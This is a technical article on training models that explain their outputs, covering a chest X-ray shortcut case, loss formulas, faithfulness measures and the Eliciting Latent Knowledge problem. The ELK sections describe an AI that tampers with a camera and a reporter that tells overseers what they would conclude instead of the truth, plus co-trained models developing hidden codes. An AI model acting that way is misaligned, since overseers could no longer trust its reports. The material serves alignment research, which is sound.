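# Training models that explain: optimising predictions or optimising the explanations directly

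## What it means to update a model that explains

Many machine learning models output a reason together with an answer, and some models exist only to explain another model. An *explainer* is the model, or the part of a model, that outputs the explanation. Developers can improve an explainer in two ways. They can train it until certain predictions are correct, which may also improve its explanations. Or they can collect explanations they believe are correct and train the explainer to match them. The choice matters because an explanation can read well, and even be true of the world, while misdescribing the model that output it.

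### A chest X-ray and a metal marker

A classifier might flag chest X-rays for pneumonia and give a one-sentence reason. For one film, it outputs "pneumonia" and the sentence "There is an opacity at the base of the right lung." A radiologist agrees that the opacity is there. But the label depends on a small metal marker in the corner of the image, which identifies the hospital that took the film. In the training data, pneumonia was far more common at that hospital than elsewhere.

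Although the sentence is invented, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented the marker problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained image classifiers on X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone, ignoring the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The team also trained a network to recognise hospitals, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

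In one experiment, the team varied only how common pneumonia was at each site. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.732 on films from a third system, in Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' films and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. Cropping the corner would not have solved this, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify its origin. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee later found a similar dependence on confounders in systems that detect COVID-19.

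The developers of the X-ray system could correct only the label. They would gather films that show the marker without the disease, or the disease without the marker, and supply the right label for each. In this *prediction route*, the explainer changes only through a *prediction loss*, a training error computed on something predicted, such as a label, and never on the wording of the explanation. The developers could also correct the explanatory sentence, by scoring it against a *reference explanation* that somebody supplies as the correct output for that film. Scoring against a reference is the *direct route*.

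Neither repair is certain to work. Label correction may stop the classifier relying on the marker, and the sentence about the opacity may then become true without being edited. It may also replace the marker with a new shortcut and leave the sentence unchanged. The effect of sentence correction depends heavily on where the reference comes from. A radiologist would write about the opacity, as the system already does, so the error would be small and training would change little. The target would be very different if someone covered the marker, saw the label flip and wrote "The label depends on the marker in the corner".

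Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, released over 38,000 sentences that explain findings on chest X-rays and can serve as reference explanations. The sentences come from radiology reports, whose writers were describing patients, not a classifier's reasoning. In *WeNLEX*, which presents a system for explaining chest X-ray classifiers, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) object that training on such sentences assumes that the model reasons as the annotators do. This assumption fails most plainly when the classifier is wrong, which is when a developer most wants an explanation.

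### Two losses and two training methods

Write $x$ for the input (the film), $y$ for the correct label, $\hat{y}$ for the label that the model outputs, $e$ for the explanation that it outputs, and $e^{*}$ for the reference explanation. The usual prediction loss for a classifier is

$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The explanation loss does the same for each word of the reference in turn, given the words before it:

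$$L_{\text{expl}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(e^{*}_{t} \mid x, e^{*}_{<t}).$$

(If the explainer also receives a label as input, the label joins $x$ behind the bar.) Developers who want both losses add them with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{pred}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{expl}}.$$

This formula goes back at least to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). They took a large set of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and paid crowd workers to explain each label. They needed the weight because the explanation loss is summed over all the words of a sentence, which makes it much larger than the label loss. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy. When the team marked 100 test examples, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct among those with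 a correct label. A similar network trained and selected for explanations alone reached 49.8%. The sample is small and the two runs differed in more than the weight, but a developer who tunes $\alpha$ on label accuracy should not expect the best explanations.

If the explainer has to account for an existing classifier, mistakes included, the target of the prediction loss should be the classifier's output $\hat{y}$, not the correct label. Rio-Torto and colleagues use this target, so when their classifier wrongly outputs "pneumonia", the explainer is trained to write a sentence from which "pneumonia" can be predicted.

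Supervised fine-tuning is one of two training methods that recur in this field. It starts from an already trained model and trains it on inputs paired with the desired outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the model gives each desired word or label a higher probability.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own output, a scoring rule assigns that output a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The rule can score anything measurable, including whether a second model guesses the right label from the explanation. Both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can be used to optimise either predictions or explanations, since a reward can measure how closely an explanation matches $e^{*}$ and fine-tuning can fit labels alone.

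### Which parameters each loss can reach

A label and an explanation can appear in either order, or together. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, write the options as factorisations of one probability:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, e) = p(y \mid x)\,p(e \mid x, y).$$

The left side describes a model that outputs the prediction and explanation together, the middle one that explains and then predicts, and the right side one that predicts and then explains. The three are algebraically equal, but they differ a good deal in what a training error can change.

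In the **explain-then-predict** version of the X-ray system, one part, the *explainer*, outputs the sentence, and a second part, the *reader*, outputs the label from the sentence, with or without the film. If the reader does not see the film, the arrangement is called a *bottleneck*. The explanation loss trains the explainer. The prediction loss trains the reader, and it also trains the explainer only if the training signal can pass back through the sentence. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through a series of discrete word choices, so developers have to use reinforcement learning or replace the words with continuous vectors during training. Camburu and colleagues instead trained the explainer and reader separately, so label errors never changed the explanations.

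**Predict, then explain.** The classifier predicts the label first, and the explainer receives that label together with the film. The ordinary label loss trains only the classifier and doesn't depend on what the explanation says. The explanation loss trains the explainer. It also changes the classifier if the explainer uses the classifier's features and the developers have not frozen them.

A prediction loss can still train an explainer of this kind if something makes a second prediction from the explanation. In *WeNLEX* the explainer outputs a vector that stands for a sentence, another network turns the vector into an image, and the classifier processes that image. One loss compares the classifier's internal features for this image with its features for the real film (averaged over the sentences, if the film has several findings), and another compares the resulting label with the original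 one. Everything stays continuous during training, so gradients flow back to the explainer. Rio-Torto and colleagues ran this with a frozen classifier and with one trained alongside the explainer. In the second case they computed both losses with a frozen copy of the classifier, which they refreshed every 1,000 steps. Without the copy, the system could have lowered the losses by changing how the classifier processes the generated images.

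The simplest way to optimise predictions and explanations together is to treat every pair of label and explanation as one class. *TED* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) does this. A loan model then has one class for "reject, insufficient salary" and another for "reject, too much existing debt", and a single classification loss scores the pair. The model's explanations are only as accurate as the ones in the training data.

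More often the two outputs share most of a network. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes this as multi-task learning. Both losses train the shared parameters, while any parameters that serve only one output are trained only by that output's loss. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used one language model for both tasks, with a prefix word to indicate the task, so both losses train practically every weight. Whether the outputs share parameters is a separate choice from their order. One of the 2018 *e-SNLI* models is predict-then-explain, because its explanation part is given the label as its first word, but both parts use the same encoder and both losses train it.

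When the label and the X-ray sentence are produced from shared features, correcting the label can change the sentence, because the label loss changes those features. But sharing features does not make the sentence mention the marker, because neither loss compares the sentence with what the label depends on.

The arrangements also differ in how many reference explanations they need. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained the same language model in all three ways on the *e-SNLI* data. With explanations for only 10% of the examples, test accuracy on the labels was 83.87% for explain-then-predict, 87.65% for the joint model and 90.81% for predict-then-explain, whose classifier can learn from every labelled example. With all the explanations, the gap nearly closed (89.22%, 90.91% and 90.81%, in the same order). Explain-then-predict did worse partly because its classifier was trained on human explanations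 but then had to work from generated ones. Predict-then-explain is therefore accurate even with few reference explanations, but it is also the arrangement in which the ordinary label loss does least to improve the explanation.

### Three meanings of a good explanation

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the output. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it convinces a reader or agrees with what the reader can check. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two. Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on a hospital's marker in the corner of a chest X-ray. The explanation "There is an opacity at the base of the right lung" would be plausible but unfaithful. "The marker in the corner is the kind this hospital uses" would be faithful, but no radiologist would accept it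 as grounds for a diagnosis.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that training a text generator on reference explanations does not guarantee that its explanations will be faithful. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They conclude that nobody can supply training targets for faithfulness either. That seems too strong for a case like the marker, where covering part of the image answers at least part of the question. Still, such experiments test only particular consequences of the model's computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that every existing test of faithfulness is a proxy of this sort, and that different proxies can disagree.

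Similarity to a reference explanation is a poor proxy for an explanation's quality. Hase and colleagues point out that it fails when the model is wrong. If a classifier flags an X-ray of clear lungs, the reference sentence still describes clear lungs, so the explanation that scores best against it contradicts the label it should explain.

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly". This implies that it would also answer "yes" for penguins. The paper measures *precision*, the fraction of such implied answers that the model actually gives. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. Precision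 did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to produce explanations that people approve of may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

An observer may also predict well without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict twice, first from the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and then with the explanation added. It credits the explanation only with the improvement.

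How close simulatability comes to faithfulness is disputed. Chen and colleagues treat it as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer has to be a person. A printout of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to such an observer. An explanation can also allow good predictions without being faithful. In the X-ray example, "The classifier flags films from Mount Sinai" lets a reader predict most labels correctly on ordinary films, but the classifier uses the marker rather than the hospital itself, so the reader's prediction fails if the marker is pasted onto an NIH film. A simulatability score therefore depends heavily on which changed inputs the tester picks.

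### Three kinds of explainer

Classifiers that justify their labels, such as the X-ray system and the *e-SNLI* models, are the oldest kind of model that explains. Their prediction loss is computed on the label. People can usually write reference explanations for them, but these describe the case rather than the classifier.

The second kind of model reports on its own behaviour. Typically it is a language model that answers a question and then explains its answer, and observers use the explanation to predict how it will answer a related question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, for example two heart patients who differ only in age. If the model's answer changes with age, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. Seeing the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors,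 depending on the model. The models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models, which suggests that models have some access to facts about themselves that an outsider lacks. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction.

The third kind of explainer describes another network's *activations*, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer and position. It might take a vector from inside the X-ray classifier and output "metal marker, upper corner". Nobody can write a reference description by looking at the numbers, so a developer has to check the text against either an experiment on the classifier or a prediction. In one such check, a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone, much as *WeNLEX* tests whether the classifier's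 features can be recovered from a sentence.

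## What each loss guarantees and what it leaves open

A low prediction loss guarantees that an explainer's explanations carry a certain amount of information about whatever the reader predicts, while a low explanation loss guarantees that they resemble the references. Even when both losses are low, an explanation can misstate what produced the label.

### How much information a low prediction loss guarantees

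Take a bottleneck, where the reader outputs a label from the explanation alone. Write $q(y \mid e)$ for the probability that the reader gives to label $y$ after explanation $e$. With logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit, the average prediction loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(y \mid e)\right].$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the explanation. $H(Y \mid E)$ is the average uncertainty left after reading it, for an ideal reader who knows exactly how often each label occurs with each explanation. Their difference, $I(E;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid E)$, is the information the explanation carries about the label.

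A real reader cannot beat the ideal one on average, because its loss splits into two parts:

$$L = H(Y \mid E) + \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid e) \,\|\, q(y \mid e)\big)\right].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the true ones, $p(y \mid e)$, and it is never negative. So $L$ is at least $H(Y \mid E)$, which gives

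$$I(E;Y) \ge H(Y) - L.$$

Barber and Agakov published this bound in 2003, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves it step by step for a label predicted from an input.

If half the films show pneumonia, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the explanations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. A reader that gave the correct label a probability of 0.87 on every film would have this loss. Most software uses natural logarithms. A loss of 0.2 in those units is 0.29 bits, which guarantees only 0.71 bits.

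The guarantee is much weaker when one label is rare. Only 1.2% of the NIH films described earlier showed pneumonia, so $H(Y)$ is about 0.09 bits and a loss of 0.2 bits guarantees nothing. A reader that ignored the explanations and always gave pneumonia a probability of 1.2% would have a loss of about 0.09 bits. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that getting an estimate from the bound requires knowing the entropy.

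The bound holds even if the reader is weak and training is imperfect, but the loss must be averaged over the kind of film in question. Developers should compute it on new films, because a reader that has memorised its training sentences can have almost no loss on them even if those sentences carry no information about labels in general. A low loss on ordinary films guarantees nothing for films on which someone has pasted the marker.

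A high loss is harder to interpret than a low one. The loss tracks the information in the reader's output more closely than the information in its input, as *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) points out. If the explanations were in Portuguese and the reader had learned only English, the loss would be high however informative the explanations were.

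Without the bottleneck, the reader also sees the film, so the bound applies to the film and the explanation together and guarantees nothing about the explanation alone. The film may supply all the information. Comparing the loss with and without the explanation only partly solves this, because it measures how much the explanation helps one particular, limited reader. An ideal reader would gain nothing from even the best explanation, since an explainer that works from the film alone cannot add information to it.

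That reader may hardly use the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested language models that had to predict a classifier's output, and the results fit the hypothesis that the models rely mainly on what they already know about the task. On IMDB film reviews, an easy task, their predictions matched the correct label nearly 100% of the time whatever the prompt contained. Explicitly telling them to simulate the classifier did not bring them closer to its behaviour. An existing test, ConSim, gives the classes anonymous names so that the reader has to use the explanation to find out what they mean.

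### Swapping two reasons at zero loss

The bound concerns how much information an explanation contains, and the same amount can take many forms. Suppose there are four films, and the classifier labels each one based on the finding it shows. A true sentence about the film is then also faithful.

| Film | Label | True explanation | After a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | opacity in the right lung | both lungs clear |
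| 2 | pneumonia | opacity in the left lung | opacity in the left lung |
| 3 | no pneumonia | both lungs clear | opacity in the right lung |
| 4 | no pneumonia | left lung collapsed | left lung collapsed |

With the true explanations, a reader can give the correct label a probability of 1 on every film, so the loss is zero. After the swap, films 1 and 3 have each other's explanations. A *co-trained* reader, which developers update together with the explainer, can learn that "both lungs clear" goes with pneumonia and "opacity in the right lung" goes with its absence, so the loss can be zero again. The explanations still carry 1 bit of information about the label, but two of the four are false.

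The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling $\pi$ of the explanations. If the explainer outputs $\pi(e)$ instead of $e$, and the new reader $q'$ satisfies $q'(y \mid \pi(e)) = q(y \mid e)$, every term of the loss stays the same. An explainer can also use the same sentence for several films, which gives 256 ways to assign the four sentences to the four films. In 84 of these, no sentence appears with both labels, so a co-trained reader can reach zero loss, but only one of the 84 gives every film a true sentence.

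*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar point about models that describe activations, arguing that two networks could communicate perfectly in an invented code that no person can read.

The relabelling argument assumes that both networks can represent the new code and that training can find it. The second assumption is doubtful when the reader starts as a pretrained language model, because such a model already associates "opacity" with disease. Suppose the reader gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for each true explanation. If the explainer makes the swap before the reader adapts, the average loss jumps from about 0.01 bits to 3.3 bits. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the loss, so it is unlikely to make such a jump.

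No such barrier prevents small changes of wording. "Opacity" and "shadow" mean much the same in a sentence about a lung, and an explainer could learn to use one for films it classifies with high confidence and the other for films it classifies with low confidence. This is *encoding*, in which the form or choice of an explanation, rather than its stated content, carries the answer. Researchers have measured encoding in models that explain with selected words or named concepts.

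### When the reader stays fixed

Freezing the reader prevents the swap in the table, because a reader trained on the true explanations would get films 1 and 3 wrong under that swap. But 16 of the 84 zero-loss assignments remain, because films 1 and 2 can each have either of the two opacity sentences, and films 3 and 4 can each have either of the other two. The explainer could name the wrong lung every time without changing the loss, since a frozen reader fixes a word's meaning only where that meaning changes the prediction.

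Freezing the reader also favours exaggeration. Suppose the frozen reader gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 after "opacity in the right lung" and 0.99 after "dense opacities in both lungs, typical of pneumonia". The loss is 0.15 bits for the first sentence and 0.01 for the second, even on a film with a single faint opacity. With unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, the explainer would describe every film with pneumonia using the same sentence, the one that most raises the reader's probability of pneumonia. If the reader is a neural network, that sentence might not make sense to a person.

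Developers can reduce this freedom by having the reader predict more than the label. If the reader also had to predict which finding each film shows, only one of the 16 assignments would keep a loss of zero. Predictions about changed inputs, such as the label the classifier gives after someone covers the marker, are even more useful for faithfulness because they concern the classifier and not just the film.

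A human reader starts with the ordinary meanings of words, which gradient descent cannot alter. But people learn from feedback. A radiologist who sees the correct label after every explanation could slowly learn a code, much as a co-trained reader does. Confident, plausible explanations also persuade people, so an explainer can raise its reward by exaggerating.

### The explanation loss is lowest for a copy of the references

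On the direct route nobody needs a reader to fix the meaning of the words, because the references are already in ordinary English. The weakness is that the explainer learns whatever the references contain. Write $r(e \mid x)$ for how often the people who write references would produce explanation $e$ for film $x$, and $p(e \mid x)$ for the explainer's own probability. The word-by-word loss adds up to the loss for the whole sentence, and its average splits in the same way as the prediction loss did:

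$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{expl}}] = H(E^{*} \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(r(e \mid x) \,\|\, p(e \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Training cannot change the first term, which is how much the references vary for the same film. The second term is zero only when $p = r$. The explainer with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the references in their existing proportions, including their mistakes.

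Suppose that for one kind of film, 70% of the references correctly mention an opacity and 30% mistakenly mention fluid. The explainer with the lowest explanation loss gives the mistaken sentence a probability of 0.3, for an average loss of 0.88 bits. An explainer that gives the mistaken sentence a probability of only 0.01 is more accurate, but it ranks far worse, with an average loss of 2.00 bits.

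If the developers always take the most probable sentence instead of sampling, this mistake disappears from the output. If the proportions were reversed, doing this would raise the error rate from 70% to 100%. The example also shows why explanation losses are hard to compare across datasets. References written to a fixed template vary little, so even a mediocre explainer can have a low loss on them.

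This result assumes enough capacity and data to match the references exactly. A smaller model, or one whose training stops early, may not learn irregular errors in the references. It will still learn a systematic error, such as annotators always mistaking one kind of shadow for fluid, about as easily as a correct habit. The formula also applies only to inputs like those in training. In predict-then-explain systems, developers usually train the explainer on films paired with their correct labels. When the classifier later outputs a wrong label, the explainer receives a combination that was rare or absent in training, so the explanation loss does little or nothing to control what it writes.

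### Two classifiers with the same explanation loss

Suppose every film with pneumonia in the training data shows both an opacity and the hospital's marker, and no other film shows either. Classifier A bases its label on the opacity and classifier B on the marker. Both are right on every film, so they have the same prediction loss. Each has a copy of the same explainer, trained on radiologists' sentences. Both systems output "There is an opacity at the base of the right lung" for the same films, so they also have the same explanation loss. But the sentence is faithful only for A, because B bases its label on the marker.

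Adding the losses cannot separate the two systems, because neither loss compares the sentence with the cause of the label. If the systems have the same $L_{\text{pred}}$ and the same $L_{\text{expl}}$, they also have the same $\alpha L_{\text{pred}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{expl}}$ for any $\alpha$.

Testing on new films can reveal B's mistake without revealing that its explanation is bad. On a film of clear lungs with the marker, B's prediction loss rises, but the explainer still writes "Both lungs are clear", which matches the radiologist's reference. The explanation loss would differ between A and B only if the references described the classifiers themselves, like the earlier one about covering the marker.

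Shared features may help in practice. If a small network can represent either the opacity or the marker but not both, the explanation loss will make it keep the opacity, and the label will then have to depend on the opacity too. A network with unlimited capacity can represent both, so the label no longer has to depend on the opacity. A bottleneck makes the label depend on the explanation itself, because the reader must predict the label from the sentence alone. But the explainer might write "opacity" whenever the marker is present, in which case the marker would still determine the label through the sentence.

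Explanations can correlate strongly with labels without stating what caused them. Jang and Lukasiewicz measured this correlation by training a separate model to output the label from the generated explanation alone. On five-choice commonsense questions, this model was right 57.99% of the time with explanations from the predict-then-explain model, 52.01% with those from the joint model and 36.15% with those from explain-then-predict. With human explanations it reached 69.12%. On the *e-SNLI* sentence pairs, the results for the three models were much closer, at 89.94%, 89.74% and 88.27%. Jang and Lukasiewicz call this correlation a necessary property of faithful explanations. It is far from sufficient, and the measure favours the predict-then-explain model because its explainer receives the predicted label as an input.

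### The translator and the imitator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that an important ambiguity remains even when the references contain no mistakes. The explainer in that paper has to report what a model knows about the world rather than the cause of a label, but it learns from human answers in the same way.

In their scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network has to represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, an explainer that reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still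 on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, where people can tell what happened from the video and the actions.

Two different reporters would fit these answers. A *translator* finds the network's own representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. An *imitator*, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video. Wherever the annotators are right, both give the same answers and have the same loss. When tampering leaves no trace on the video, the translator answers "no" and the imitator answers "yes". If the training data includes such a case with the annotators' wrong answer, the imitator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistake.

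*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the simpler example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a weather report. The report contains measurements such as rainfall and temperature. The developers never observe whether the sun was shining, so their feedback on answers about sunshine cannot depend directly on it.

Even a few mistaken reference answers could matter. The fewer examples the translator needs to learn, the more errors training can tolerate. Christiano and colleagues think that if 10,000 examples are enough, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is safe. They suggest counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, so that the translator would not be penalised for disagreeing with annotators who were guessing.

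The argument doesn't depend on perfect optimisation, since the two reporters get the same loss at any level of training that makes them behave alike. But it doesn't show which one training would find. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a network would learn to translate, because the predictor already represents what is going on. They ran no experiments, and they reject a training strategy if they can describe any coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. The argument therefore shows that the loss doesn't guarantee a translator, but not that failure is probable. It also applies only to new kinds of cases, because the imitator is just as accurate as the translator on inputs like the training examples.

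### Attempts to break the tie

One reply is that a penalty on complexity would favour the translator, because the imitator has to contain a whole model of how people reason and so needs more capacity. Christiano and colleagues answer that translation could be more complex still if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object that people recognise, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The complexity of the rules that people expect those objects to follow may grow more slowly. A predictor whose data includes people may also already contain a model of them, which the imitator could reuse.

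Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so the translator can look up the result faster than the imitator can reason afresh from the video. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy to answer from the video, so the method needs training cases that are hard for the imitator. They leave open whether anyone could construct such cases.

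Better annotators help only partly. A person who plans the tampering can label it correctly even when an observer would miss it. But a reporter that gives the best conclusion anyone could draw from the evidence in human terms would also fit those labels, and it would still fail on tampering that depends on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but perhaps not everything the predictor has learned, at least without far more computation than it took to train the predictor.

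The Alignment Research Center, which published the argument, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample for each of the main types of proposal. One winner proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts a false screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while the imitator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, adding "not" barely changes the representation even though it describes a very different world, so the penalty could fall on the translator.

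A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), varies the quality of oversight during training and gives the model that quality as an input. At deployment, the developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model therefore has to extrapolate to a standard that no annotator applied. Translation is one way to do that, but imitating a somewhat more careful human would also fit the training data.

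The largest group of prizewinners proposed something close to the prediction route. They would train a second model to use the reporter's answers for another task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and reward the reporter when its answers help. A reporter that imitates people should do worse, because it leaves out whatever people cannot see. But the two models are trained together, so they can develop a code. The reporter could convey a lot of information through its phrasing, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot settle.

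Entrants suggested removing the phrasing, asking only questions with few possible answers, and penalising answers that contradict each other. The Alignment Research Center replied that observations would still not constrain some facts, the simplest example being what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and that the reporter could encode information in its claims about them. This counterexample works only if the encoding is also easy to compute. The organisation regarded that as a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes to the proposals that it could defeat only with this counterexample.

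## Training on explanations written by people

Developers who optimise explanations directly usually train the model on reference explanations written by people. They have to collect these explanations, decide which part of the model will output its own, set the weight between the prediction and explanation losses, and choose when to stop training. The main experiments on these choices date from 2017 to 2022, and most used networks far smaller than current language models.

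### Collecting the reasons

The *e-SNLI* explanations came from 6,325 crowd workers. Camburu and colleagues showed them each pair of sentences with its correct label, so they were justifying an answer they had been given. A worker first highlighted the words that mattered most for the label, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. For a contradiction, the worker had to highlight words in both sentences. The web page rejected very short explanations and copies of either sentence. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women."

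Many workers still filled in templates, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". This kind of template gives away the label without explaining it, so a network that learns to use the template is encoding the answer. The team searched for these templates and collected new explanations for the 11% of examples that matched. In their final count, 9.62% of all explanations were wrong, as were 19.55% of those for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons. *NILE* (2020) also describes dropping every training example whose explanation contains the whole of either sentence, which left about 532,000 examples.

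Good references can become bad ones when developers reuse them. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the data in which a photograph replaces the first sentence of each pair. It keeps the old explanations for training, but only 57% of those in a sample of correctly labelled pairs were relevant to the photograph. One was "Cooking in his apartment is cooking", which doesn't describe what the picture shows. About 31% of the training pairs labelled "neutral" had the wrong label, because a photograph contains more information than its caption.

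A fixed list of reasons is easier to control than free text. In *TED*, an expert gives each training example a label and a reason from such a list. Hind and colleagues note that an auditor can read every reason the system could give. But "insufficient salary" and "salary too low" would count as different reasons unless somebody merged them. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) adds that *TED* works best when people create the label and the reason at the same time. If a bank's records show only that a borrower defaulted, the reason is hard to work out from the loan application.

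### Choosing the arrangement

A bottleneck needs explanations that make sense without the input. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to predict the label from the human explanations alone, and it was correct for 96.83% of the test pairs. Some explanations are still ambiguous without the input. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

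Other tasks suit a bottleneck less well. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on *e-SNLI* and on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions with human explanations. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", and a reader that sees only this has to guess the answer choices. On the five-choice questions, a reader given only the human explanations was right 68.63% of the time, compared with 80.84% for one that also saw the question. On *e-SNLI*, where the instructions had asked for self-contained explanations, also seeing the input raised accuracy only from 97.67% to 98.72%.

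Wiegreffe and colleagues also compared a joint model with a model trained only to write explanations. They gave both sets of explanations to a third model, which had been trained on human explanations. On the five-choice questions, this model answered 53.15% correctly with the joint model's explanations and 45.45% with the other model's, so training on labels made the explanations more informative about the answer.

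But when a reader could already see the question, the joint model's explanations lowered its accuracy by 6.06 points and the other model's lowered it by 12.77 points, compared with a reader given the question alone. Human explanations raised accuracy by 19.09 points. A reader trained on human explanations learns to rely on them, so its accuracy falls when a model supplies worse ones.

### Setting the weight between the losses

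The *e-SNLI* results give an idea of how far an explanation loss summed over words can outweigh the label loss. The joint model had a perplexity of 10.58 on its explanations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so this is a loss of about 2.36 per word in natural-logarithm units. For an explanation of 12 words, the total is 28.3. Suppose the label loss is 0.4, which is plausible for a three-way classifier that is right 84% of the time. At the weight the team chose, $\alpha = 0.6$, the two terms are

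$$0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 28.3 \approx 11.3.$$

The explanation still accounts for almost the whole loss. The terms would be equal only if $\alpha$ were about 0.986, which is outside the range of 0.1 to 0.9 that the team tried.

Dividing the explanation loss by the number of words removes the effect of length. Even then, equal losses would not have equal influence on the shared parameters, because updates depend on the gradients of the losses, not their values. Part of the explanation loss also comes from variation between annotators, which training cannot reduce. Developers therefore have to try several weights for the two losses and measure the quality of both predictions and explanations.

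Label accuracy alone is a poor guide to which weight on the explanation loss produces good explanations. Over five runs, the *e-SNLI* joint model averaged 83.96% on the labels, against 84.01% for the same network without explanations, so adding the explanation loss barely changed label accuracy.

### Choosing when to stop

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. For explanations, an obvious score is BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a generated sentence shares with human-written references. Camburu and colleagues found that BLEU doesn't work for this purpose. The joint model scored 22.40 against two human explanations, almost the same as a third human explanation (22.51), although most of the model's explanations were wrong. A model trained on explanations alone, with an attention mechanism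 that let it refer back to individual words of the input, scored higher than the human explanation, at 27.58, even though about a third of its explanations were wrong.

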